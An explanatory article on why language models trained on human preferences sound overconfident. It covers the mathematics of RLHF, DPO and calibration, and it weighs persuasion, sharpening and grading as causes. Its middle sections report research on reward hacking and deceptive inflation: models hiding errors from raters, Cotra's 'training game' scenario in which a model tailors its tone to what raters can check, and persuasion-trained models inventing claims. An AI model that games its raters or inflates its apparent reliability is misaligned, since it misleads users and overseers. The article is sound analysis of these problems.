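# Rewarded assertiveness: why language models trained on human preferences sound too sure

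## How preference training works and how overconfidence is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have been trained further, and much of that training relies on people comparing answers and picking the one they prefer. Models trained this way tend to sound surer than their accuracy warrants, and researchers disagree about why.

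A model asked for the capital of Mauritania can reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". All three replies are right and differ only in how sure they sound. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, calls expressions of certainty strengtheners and expressions of uncertainty weakeners, more commonly called hedges. A reply with neither is a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard questions about capitals, with the answer itself cut off, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after either a strengthener or a plain statement, but only about 10% of the time after a hedge. A model that never hedges therefore comes across as confident even if it never says it is certain.

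An answer's assertiveness is how confident it sounds to a reader, regardless of its accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters trust assertive answers too much and miss more of the errors in them. Models trained on raters' choices are overconfident, meaning they claim or imply a better chance of being right than they turn out to have. Raters' misplaced trust may cause this overconfidence, but whether it does depends on how training uses raters' choices and on what exactly "overconfident" means.

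### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Its loss at each step is the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gives 90% probability to continuations that occur 60% of the time could therefore lower its loss by giving them 60% instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on this point to explain why base models mostly give sensible probabilities.

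Early base models had no explicit way of following instructions, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives them one by training the model to imitate example answers written by people, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 this way, with about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors, before moving on to the stages of preference training.

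Ouyang and colleagues had the contractors rank between four and nine of their models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Raters agreed about 73% of the time. The researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user while gathering training data, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

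Training needs far more judgements than contractors can supply, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict them. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, $R$. Its loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability, namely the reward model's estimate that a rater would prefer the chosen answer. If both answers get the same reward, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen answer brings the loss down to 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected answer pushes it up to 2.13.

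The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one by a margin that matches how consistently raters prefer it. The formula has no term for truth. Truth affects the scores only to the extent that raters notice it and choose accordingly, and the same applies to everything else they respond to, including tone.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers with the same content, one hedged and the other plain, and choose the plain one 60% of the time. The loss is then lowest when $\sigma$ of the score difference equals 0.6, so the plain answer scores higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The reward model learns the raters' average preference even if they often disagree on individual pairs.

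In the last stage the model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Left alone, it would drive the model towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate, so a penalty holds the model near its SFT version. The quantity to maximise is

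$$\mathbb{E}\,[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its distribution over answers has moved from that of the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Comparisons, reward model and optimisation together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

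The best possible model under this objective has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the 60% example, the reward difference of 0.41 favours the plain answer by a factor of about 58 if $\beta = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration. A model that gave the hedged and plain answers equally often after SFT would, at the optimum, hedge about one time in 59. A real run may not reach the optimum, and in real pairs tone is mixed up with length and content. Still, a mild preference among raters can turn into near-uniform behaviour in the model, even if no rater feels strongly.

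The bias need not favour confidence. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the faults their models still had after training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula above round. If the reward determines the best model, one can also read the reward off the model: it equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The pairwise loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels and leaves

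$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is largest when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with much simpler implementation and steadier training. For overconfidence, it matters more that DPO keeps the pairs and any bias in them. If models trained with DPO are also overconfident, a faulty reward model can't be the whole explanation.

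### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), but its reports don't show which answers are wrong.

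The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $B_m$ is the $m$-th group and $n$ the total number of answers. Take ten answers in two groups:

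| Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.20$.

The same ten answers also show how ECE can mislead. If the model had got three right in the lower group, accuracy there would be 60% and the model would be underconfident on those questions, but the ECE would still be 0.20 because the formula ignores the direction of the gap. A model that gave 50% confidence to all ten answers and got five right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

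ECE also depends on how answers are grouped by confidence. Guo and colleagues divided the confidence scale into intervals of equal width, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used ten groups with equal numbers of answers. It is fairly safe to compare two models' ECE figures within one paper, but often not across papers.

### Three things that go by the name of confidence

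The ECE formula takes one confidence figure per answer and works the same wherever that figure comes from. Researchers have used different sources for this figure, which accounts for much of the apparent disagreement about overconfident models.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer token. Kadavath and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. They stress that the model has to see the options first. Otherwise the probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. The same paper uses a variant called P(True), in which the model sees a proposed answer and its confidence is the probability it gives to that answer being true.

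For free-form answers, researchers can instead measure confidence by how often repeated samples agree in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use the capital of France to show why meaning matters. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, its most likely string has a probability of only 0.5, but its confidence in Paris as the answer is 0.9. Nakkiran and colleagues estimated this kind of confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question, reducing each to a short standard form (for many questions with the help of another model), and taking the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 reduce to "Paris", the model's confidence is 70%.

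By this measure, base models were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on grade-school maths problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the samples.

Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in its text. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a percentage and, separately, a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, describes a version in which the model states its confidence before it answers. That figure is then compared with its accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question.

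Hedges and strengtheners also express confidence, although without a number. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to mark their certainty while answering four-option questions. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a hedge. The markers were therefore informative, but the models expressed certainty about answers that were wrong nearly half the time.

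A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly miscalibrated on another. Pretraining shapes token probabilities directly, through a loss that penalizes inaccurate ones. A model learns to write "I'm 90% sure" as it learns any other phrase, from texts in which people use it and later from what raters prefer. Nothing forces the stated 90% to match the underlying probabilities. For example, a model could answer "Paris" in 60 of 100 samples and state 95% confidence every time.

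*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, and confirms an earlier finding on GPT-4 that RLHF can worsen the calibration of a model's probabilities. Yet for several closed models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities, while results for the Llama chat model were mixed. Leng and colleagues found that stated confidence clusters at the top of the scale after PPO or DPO, whereas SFT models spread their scores more widely.

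The two results are compatible. *Just Ask for Calibration* compares stated confidence with token probabilities in the same trained model, while Leng and colleagues track stated confidence across a stage of training. Stated confidence can become less calibrated during training and still be better calibrated than token probabilities that deteriorated more. Similarly, a finding about token probabilities doesn't show how an answer will sound, and a model's tone can become blunter without changing those probabilities.

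People who use a chat assistant see only its text, so its assertiveness and stated confidence can mislead them. Developers publish little about either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they offer this as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included such results, but later releases did not. Much of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers, who often study open or older models.

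There are three proposed explanations for the overconfidence. According to the learned-persuasion account, models become assertive because raters accept some wrong answers that they would have rejected if the answers had sounded less sure. According to the sharpening account, overconfidence is a side effect of training that concentrates probability on answers the model was already likely to give and teaches a more direct style. According to the third account, overconfidence comes from grading answers only as right or wrong, which gives credit for a lucky guess but never for "I don't know".

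## The case that models learn to persuade their raters

The learned-persuasion account depends on the difference between answers that are right and answers that raters approve. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that training can exploit any case in which raters approve of something bad. In one experiment they describe, people rated a simulated robot hand on how well it grasped an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it, because the raters saw only flat renderings of the scene, in which the two looked alike.

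The robot hand presumably had no concept of a rater. Blocking the view won approval, so training reinforced it. In the weak version of learned persuasion, language models acquire a confident tone in the same way, without representing anything about raters.

In the strong version of this claim, the model adjusts its tone to the rater, sounding surer when confidence would get a wrong answer accepted and more careful when the rater would catch the mistake. To do this, it would need some internal estimate of which mistakes raters can detect.

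### What an assertive tone earns

Both versions rely on the same incentive, which a small model can show. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a rater sees one answer at a time and either approves or rejects it. An answer is right with probability $p$, and if it is wrong, the rater notices with probability $c$, the error-catching rate. The rater rejects an assertive answer only on noticing an error, so the chance of approval is

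$$1-(1-p)c$$

The rater approves a hedged answer with probability $1-h$ whatever its accuracy, where $h$ is the hedging penalty. Hedging therefore pays only if $(1-p)c > h$, or

$$p < 1-\frac{h}{c}$$

With $h = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.75 if raters catch 80% of errors, 0.5 if they catch 40%, and 0 if they catch 20%. The chances of approval look like this:

| Chance the answer is right | Hedged | Assertive, $c=0.8$ | Assertive, $c=0.4$ | Assertive, $c=0.2$ |
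|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model does better to hedge when the rater is careful ($c = 0.8$) but to assert when the rater catches only 40% of errors. At $c = 0.2$, it does better to assert even an answer that is probably wrong.

The threshold depends on how often raters catch errors in assertive answers, and the assertive tone may itself lower that rate. Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive answers, which suggests that it does. If a rater would catch 80% of errors in neutral prose but only 40% in confident prose, the threshold drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and a model that hedges honestly loses reward on every question where its chance of being right is between those two values.

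Suppose two models have identical knowledge. Half their answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 60% chance, so both models are right 75% of the time. One honestly hedges its less certain answers, and the other asserts everything. With $c = 0.8$, raters approve of the hedging model's answers 86% of the time and the assertive model's 80%. With $c = 0.4$, the figures are 88% and 90%. The assertive model's advantage in the second case is small, but optimisation can magnify even a mild preference.

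That gap is also easy to close. At $c = 0.4$, dropping the hedge from an answer with a 60% chance of being right raises approval from 0.80 to 0.84. Raising the accuracy of an assertive answer from 60% to 70% gains the same four points. To become more accurate, the model would have to learn new facts or better reasoning, but it can drop "I think" from any answer.

How low $c$ is depends on the task. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. That would put $c$ below 0.5 for a task where people could check the source text.

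The illustration assumes that raters never reject a hedged answer for being wrong, which favours hedging. If they instead catch errors in hedged answers as often as in assertive ones, and also dislike the hedge, approval of a hedged answer is $(1-h)\big(1-(1-p)c\big)$. This is lower than approval of the assertive answer at every value of $p$. Hedging can therefore raise approval only if raters are more lenient towards an error that came with a warning.

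Even a perfect rater would leave some incentive to overstate. With $c = 1$ and $h = 0.2$ the threshold is 0.8, so a model earns more reward by asserting an answer that has an 85% chance of being right than by hedging. This happens because the rater dislikes hedges, even though no error gets past them. Learned persuasion is distinguished by the additional effect of errors the rater misses.

### Selection without any model of the rater

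Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply the mathematics for the weak version. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their central theorem covers any behaviour that one can measure in an answer. Let $a$ be the share of assertive answers before optimisation, and let $m_A$ and $m_H$ be the averages of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over assertive and hedged answers. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the share of assertive answers changes by

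$$\frac{a(1-a)\,(m_A-m_H)}{a\,m_A+(1-a)\,m_H}$$

If a model asserts half its answers and $m_A$ is one and a half times $m_H$, the share rises from 50% to 60%. At the same ratio, a model that already asserts 98% of its answers gains less than one percentage point. Optimisation can only amplify variation the model already produces. In the formula, assertive answers become more common if they are over-represented among the high-reward ones, regardless of what the model represents.

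When the optimisation is gentle, the model shifts towards whichever kind of answer has the higher average reward. Under stronger optimisation, the exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so a few assertive answers with very high rewards could make the model more assertive even if assertive answers have a lower average reward. In their experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered.

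*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why high-reward answers would mislead people, using a model of raters who see only part of what happened. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user will never see them. If raters take a log without errors as a sign of success, the assistant gets more reward for hiding an error than for showing it.

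RLHF then maximises how good the outcome looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that, when observations involve no randomness, any resulting policy that is worse than the truly best one has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads raters to overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it sacrifices some actual performance to make a good impression. The proof does not assume any intention on the model's part.

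In the illustration above, the overestimate for an assertive answer is the chance that it is wrong and nobody notices, $(1-p)(1-c)$. At $p = 0.6$ and $c = 0.4$, this is 0.24, because raters approve 84% of the answers but only 60% are right. The analogy isn't exact, because a rater of factual answers usually sees the whole text. But Casper and colleagues note that a lack of time or care can have the same effect as a restricted view.

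Hosking and colleagues hold the mildest form of the weak version, suggesting that training on human preferences could inadvertently raise assertiveness. As evidence, they compare Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, with Command 52B, a commercial model that Cohere developed and fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive.

The paper presents this as preliminary, and it is weak evidence. The two models differ in size, base model and training data, and both had learned from preferences in some form. Llama 2 also wasn't uniformly bold. When asked for a sloe gin recipe without any instruction about tone, it opened with a warning that making the gin can be tricky and may be illegal in some places, while Command just gave a recipe.

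DeVilling (2025) states the weak version most forcefully in a philosophical paper, *The Polite Liar*. The paper draws on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces "structural indifference" to the truth because it rewards the impression of reliability and not the evidence behind a claim. On this view, calling the model deceptive would be a mistake, since deception needs an intention that the model lacks.

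DeVilling gives the example of a model that is 60% confident in its answer but states flatly that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712. DeVilling attributes this mismatch to raters who prefer fluent, assertive text even when the model's confidence is low.

The paper acknowledges that it offers no new data, and it overstates how indifferent the reward is to truth. DeVilling describes a reward in which "truth carries no gradient". In the illustration, each extra point of accuracy in an assertive answer raises approval by $c$ points, so truth goes unrewarded only if raters catch no errors. A rater who catches 40% of errors still rewards accuracy, though less than one who catches them all. This partial reward fits the behaviour of real assistants better than complete indifference does, because the answers they assert are right more often than the answers they hedge.

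### Tone that depends on the rater

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described a version of the stronger idea in a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a company and has to hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run; and Schemers, who have plans of their own. The child can judge them only by the impression they make. In Cotra's terms, a Sycophant model single-mindedly pursues human approval and may learn to cover up bad news to get it.

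Cotra's longer 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes the incentive for a hypothetical model called Alex, which understands both its own training and the psychology of its raters. When the raters are mistaken and Alex knows the right answer, an honest answer gets less reward than the one they believe. Alex therefore gets the most reward by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible and disregarding what its trainers intended whenever that increases its reward.

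Her argument suggests that better ratings may not fix this. If raters can be fooled in even a few training situations, the strategy that earns the most reward is to behave well while watching for those situations. Honesty earns as much as gaming the raters only if there are no such situations, and it never earns more. Switching to more thoughtful raters changes which mistakes are worth exploiting. By the same reasoning, Alex would hedge for a rater who could check the answer and drop the hedge for one who couldn't.

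Cotra was writing about the danger that far more capable future systems might seize power, and she mentions tone only in passing. She judged that GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had little awareness of its own situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a closely related behaviour "situationally-aware reward hacking" and also presents it as a hypothesis about what could emerge.

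Two objections to the strong version remain. According to the 2021 post, optimists expect models to act largely out of habit, without long-term goals, and find the comparison with job applicants too anthropomorphic. The second objection is that honesty may be easier to learn. If training rewards honest answers wherever raters can check them, the simplest policy that fits may be to answer honestly everywhere, including where raters are confused. Cotra finds this unconvincing because it assumes that training is powerful enough to produce a very capable model, yet misses a strategy that reliably earns more reward. Her reply is weaker for tone than for her main subject, because a model that always sounds sure might already get most of the available reward and so gain little from tracking what each rater can check.

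Some evidence shows what happens when training explicitly targets persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes Qwen3 models trained with a reward for shifting a receiver's belief. With a stubborn receiver, the larger of two models increased the shift it achieved from 0.37 to 0.86. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, models facing stubborn receivers also went from inventing about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

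After those 100 steps, models trained against a neutral receiver used false information at a rate of 0.73, compared with nearly 1.0 for those trained against a stubborn one. Selection alone could have produced this difference, which looks like tailoring, because the models trained against each receiver separately. Preference training rewards approval, which a model can also earn by being right.

### Where the incentive weakens

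A rater who knew how often a model sounds sure without good reason could give less weight to its tone. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and real performance would vanish if raters knew the model's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its environment, though they call this case unrealistic.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026), which examines why models promise to follow instructions and then don't, likens text shaped by RLHF to Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics in which a sender chooses what to signal to a fully rational receiver. The comparison suggests that even a rational rater who knows the model's strategy will approve some bluffs, up to a limit. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 100 questions, can tell which ones, and is graded by a rater who approves any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right. If it sounds sure on the 40 right answers and on 40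 of the 60 wrong ones, half of its confident answers are right, and the rater approves all 80. If it sounds sure on all 100, the chance falls to 40% and the rater approves none. Sounding sure about everything therefore works only if raters don't account for it, for example because they see each answer in isolation and never learn the model's track record.

The incentive also weakens as $c$ rises, so expert raters and checkable tasks are the obvious exceptions. A specialist may spot an error that a crowdworker would miss, and a program can check the answer to a sum whatever the tone of the working. Hosking and colleagues think that trained and well-motivated raters could at least partly solve the problem. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed security flaws that a coding assistant had introduced. They class the fact that humans can be misled as a fundamental limitation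 of RLHF, which better execution can reduce but not remove.

The hedging penalty $h$ can even be negative. Casper and colleagues note that raters asked to choose text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers. The threshold then exceeds 1, and a model gets more reward by hedging every answer.

Casper and colleagues also describe how training could reward confidence even when raters aren't fooled. If the base model's confident answers are right more often, raters who judge accuracy perfectly will mostly approve confident answers. The reward model may then learn to reward confidence itself, even in answers where it isn't warranted. The trained model would look as if it had learned to persuade its raters, but the cause would be the reward model generalising wrongly from sound ratings.

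### What each version predicts

Suppose researchers train two copies of one model on ratings of the same answers, one set from hurried raters and the other from raters who have the correct answers in front of them. If the weak version is right, the copy trained on the hurried ratings should end up more assertive, especially in its wrong answers. If the sharpening account is right, both copies should become overconfident, provided training concentrates their probabilities equally. If right-or-wrong grading is the cause, overconfidence should appear even when a program catches every wrong final answer, so that $c = 1$ and there is no rater to persuade.

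Giving raters the correct answers would also separate persuasion from a dislike of hedging. If an assertive tone still earns higher ratings when raters know the truth, the remaining advantage must come from the style itself. Any drop in the advantage would show how much of it came from errors that raters would otherwise have missed. The sharpening account, which relies on a general shift towards a more direct style, gives no reason to expect a drop.

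The strong version also predicts that a model's tone will change with the reader, even when the question and the model's uncertainty stay the same. The model should hedge more when told that a specialist with access to the sources will check its answer than when told that the reader is a layperson with no time to look anything up. Differences in tone between subjects wouldn't be enough to show this. If raters miss more errors in law than in arithmetic, training could make the model habitually bolder on legal questions without the model representing anything about raters.

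The model would also have to retain an internal signal of its uncertainty and selectively omit that uncertainty from its text, especially where raters can't check. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) on misled evaluators as evidence of deceptive inflation in trained models, but a model can inflate its apparent performance without retaining such a signal.

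## The case that overconfidence is a side effect of sharper output and a more direct style

A language model can become overconfident even if its raters are never fooled. The arithmetic of training can push the model's probabilities towards the extremes, which is called sharpening. Training can also teach the model a direct style with few hedges. Sharpening changes the probabilities behind an answer rather than its wording, so either part of the explanation could be true without the other.

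### How honest ratings make a calibrated model overconfident

Suppose a model faces 100 questions that look equally hard to it. On each one, it gives 70% probability to its top answer, A, and 30% to an alternative, B. A is right on 70 of the questions, so the model is calibrated. Raters then compare A with B on each question and always pick the right answer, regardless of tone.

The reward model has no more information than the language model, so it can't distinguish the 70 questions from the other 30. It learns that raters prefer A 70% of the time, so the reward gap is the log-odds of that figure, $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$.

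What training does with that gap depends on which distribution maximises the RLHF objective. For a single prompt the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The probabilities must sum to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ enforces this. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) sets out the derivation: differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero.

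$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \eta = 0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\eta$ are the same for every answer, $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ must equal $r/\beta$ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues use, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that this is the unique maximum. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is zero only if the two are identical.

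In the example, A starts with odds of 0.7 to 0.3, and the reward multiplies them by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, so the new odds are $(0.7/0.3)^{1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are 49 to 9, and the probability of A rises to 84.5%. At $\beta = 0.5$ the odds are 343 to 27, and the probability is 92.7%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the probability is 99.99%.

A is still right on 70 of the 100 questions, so the model's most likely answer is no more accurate than before, but its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 14.5 points in the first case and 22.7 in the second. Users who see one sampled answer per question benefit somewhat, because the model gives B less often. Samples were right 58% of the time before training and are now right 64% or 67% of the time, which is still below the model's confidence.

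Filtering the old model's answers gives the same 84.5%. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are A and 30 are B, and a check passes 70% of the As and 30% of the Bs. About 49 As and 9 Bs remain. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 is equivalent to requiring each answer to pass two independent checks of this kind.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the form of this result by treating the starting model as a prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence, so that the trained model approximates the posterior. If the reward added new evidence about each question, 84.5% would be the right confidence. In the example it adds none, because the reward model's 70% reflects the same uncertainty the language model already had. Training at $\beta = 1$ therefore counts that uncertainty twice, and training at $\beta = 0.5$ counts it three times.

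By the same derivation, training ends at a given target distribution only if the reward equals $\beta \log(\text{target}/\pi_0)$ plus a constant, a condition that *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* states in general form. To leave the model unchanged, the target must be the starting distribution $\pi_0$, so the logarithm is zero and A and B must get the same reward. Raters who reliably pick the right answer therefore spoil the model's calibration, which completely indifferent raters would preserve.

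Sharpening requires the reward to favour the same answer as the model. If the reward favoured B by 70 to 30 while the model favoured A by 70 to 30, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ would be 50/50, and training would make the model less sure. So the argument is strongest where the reward model has the same knowledge and gaps as the language model.

### What a higher temperature can undo

If the reward gap equals the log-odds of the starting probabilities, as it does here, training raises each probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales them to sum to 1. Sampling temperature, a setting that users or developers choose when a model generates text, does the same with the exponent $1/T$. Setting $T = 1 + 1/\beta$ therefore restores the original distribution exactly. The required temperature is 2 at $\beta = 1$ and 3 at $\beta = 0.5$.

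The effect on a question with two possible answers depends on how sure the model was to begin with:

| Before training | After, $\beta = 1$ | After, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

Training shifts mid-range probabilities the most, but it doesn't change which questions the model is more confident about, so its probabilities still help separate right answers from wrong ones after rescaling.

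The correction is exact only for answers of one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In longer answers, temperature acts on each token separately, which isn't the same as rescaling the probabilities of whole answers. On multiple-choice questions, Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature largely repaired the calibration of a model trained with RLHF.

### Preference collapse

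Korbak and colleagues show that without a KL penalty, a model trained only to maximise expected reward ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a question where 51% of raters prefer one answer to another. Training without the penalty leads the model to give that answer every time. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the model virtually ignores a minority preference.

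Researchers disagree about which part of the objective to blame. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the cause in the maximisation of expected reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty, as does *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), which proves that RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude and links this to worse calibration of token probabilities. Splitting the penalty in two helps to reconcile them:

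$$-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_0(y)]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger when the model spreads its probability more evenly, so this term resists sharpening. The other term favors answers to which the starting model already gave high probability, so the original 70/30 split counts again on top of the reward. The penalty as a whole still slows sharpening, since a very large $\beta$ leaves the model at 70/30, but it doesn't stop the sharpening at the distribution that the ratings support.

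Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the second term. At $\beta = 1$, the optimum then matches the raters' 70/30 split, whatever the starting model. Dropping the term entirely produces unnatural text, because nothing keeps the model close to ordinary language, so their practical version keeps it for strings to which the starting model assigns low probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead gives the two terms separate weights. In the worked example, an entropy weight of 2 with a weight of 1 on the other term would keep the model at 70/30.

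The experiments in the 2024 paper are weaker than its theory. Xiao and colleagues trained the small model Llama-2-7B and compared its preference between two randomly generated answers with the reward model's preference. Ordinary RLHF left a mismatch of 2.23 (a KL divergence) at $\beta = 1$, and their method reduced it to 1.57. But the ordinary RLHF model had moved only 0.01 from its starting version on their KL measure. Most of the lopsidedness in its preferences must have existed before RLHF, perhaps because the probability of a string shrinks roughly exponentially with its length, so two answers of different lengths rarely have similar probabilities. A strong preference between two strings also needn't reflect a strong preference between facts.

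### How far real models fit the pattern

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. So we can't infer a model's overconfidence from the $\beta$ its developers chose, but the distance it has moved may be a better guide.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) proves a limit of this sort. ECE can rise from the starting model to the trained model by at most the average of $2\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ over prompts. The bound is loose. In the 70/30 example at $\beta = 1$, the divergence is about 0.057, so the bound allows a rise of 0.67, while the true rise is 0.145. The paper also reports that calibration error grew as preference training went on. We would expect this from sharpening, but it is also compatible with the learned-persuasion account.

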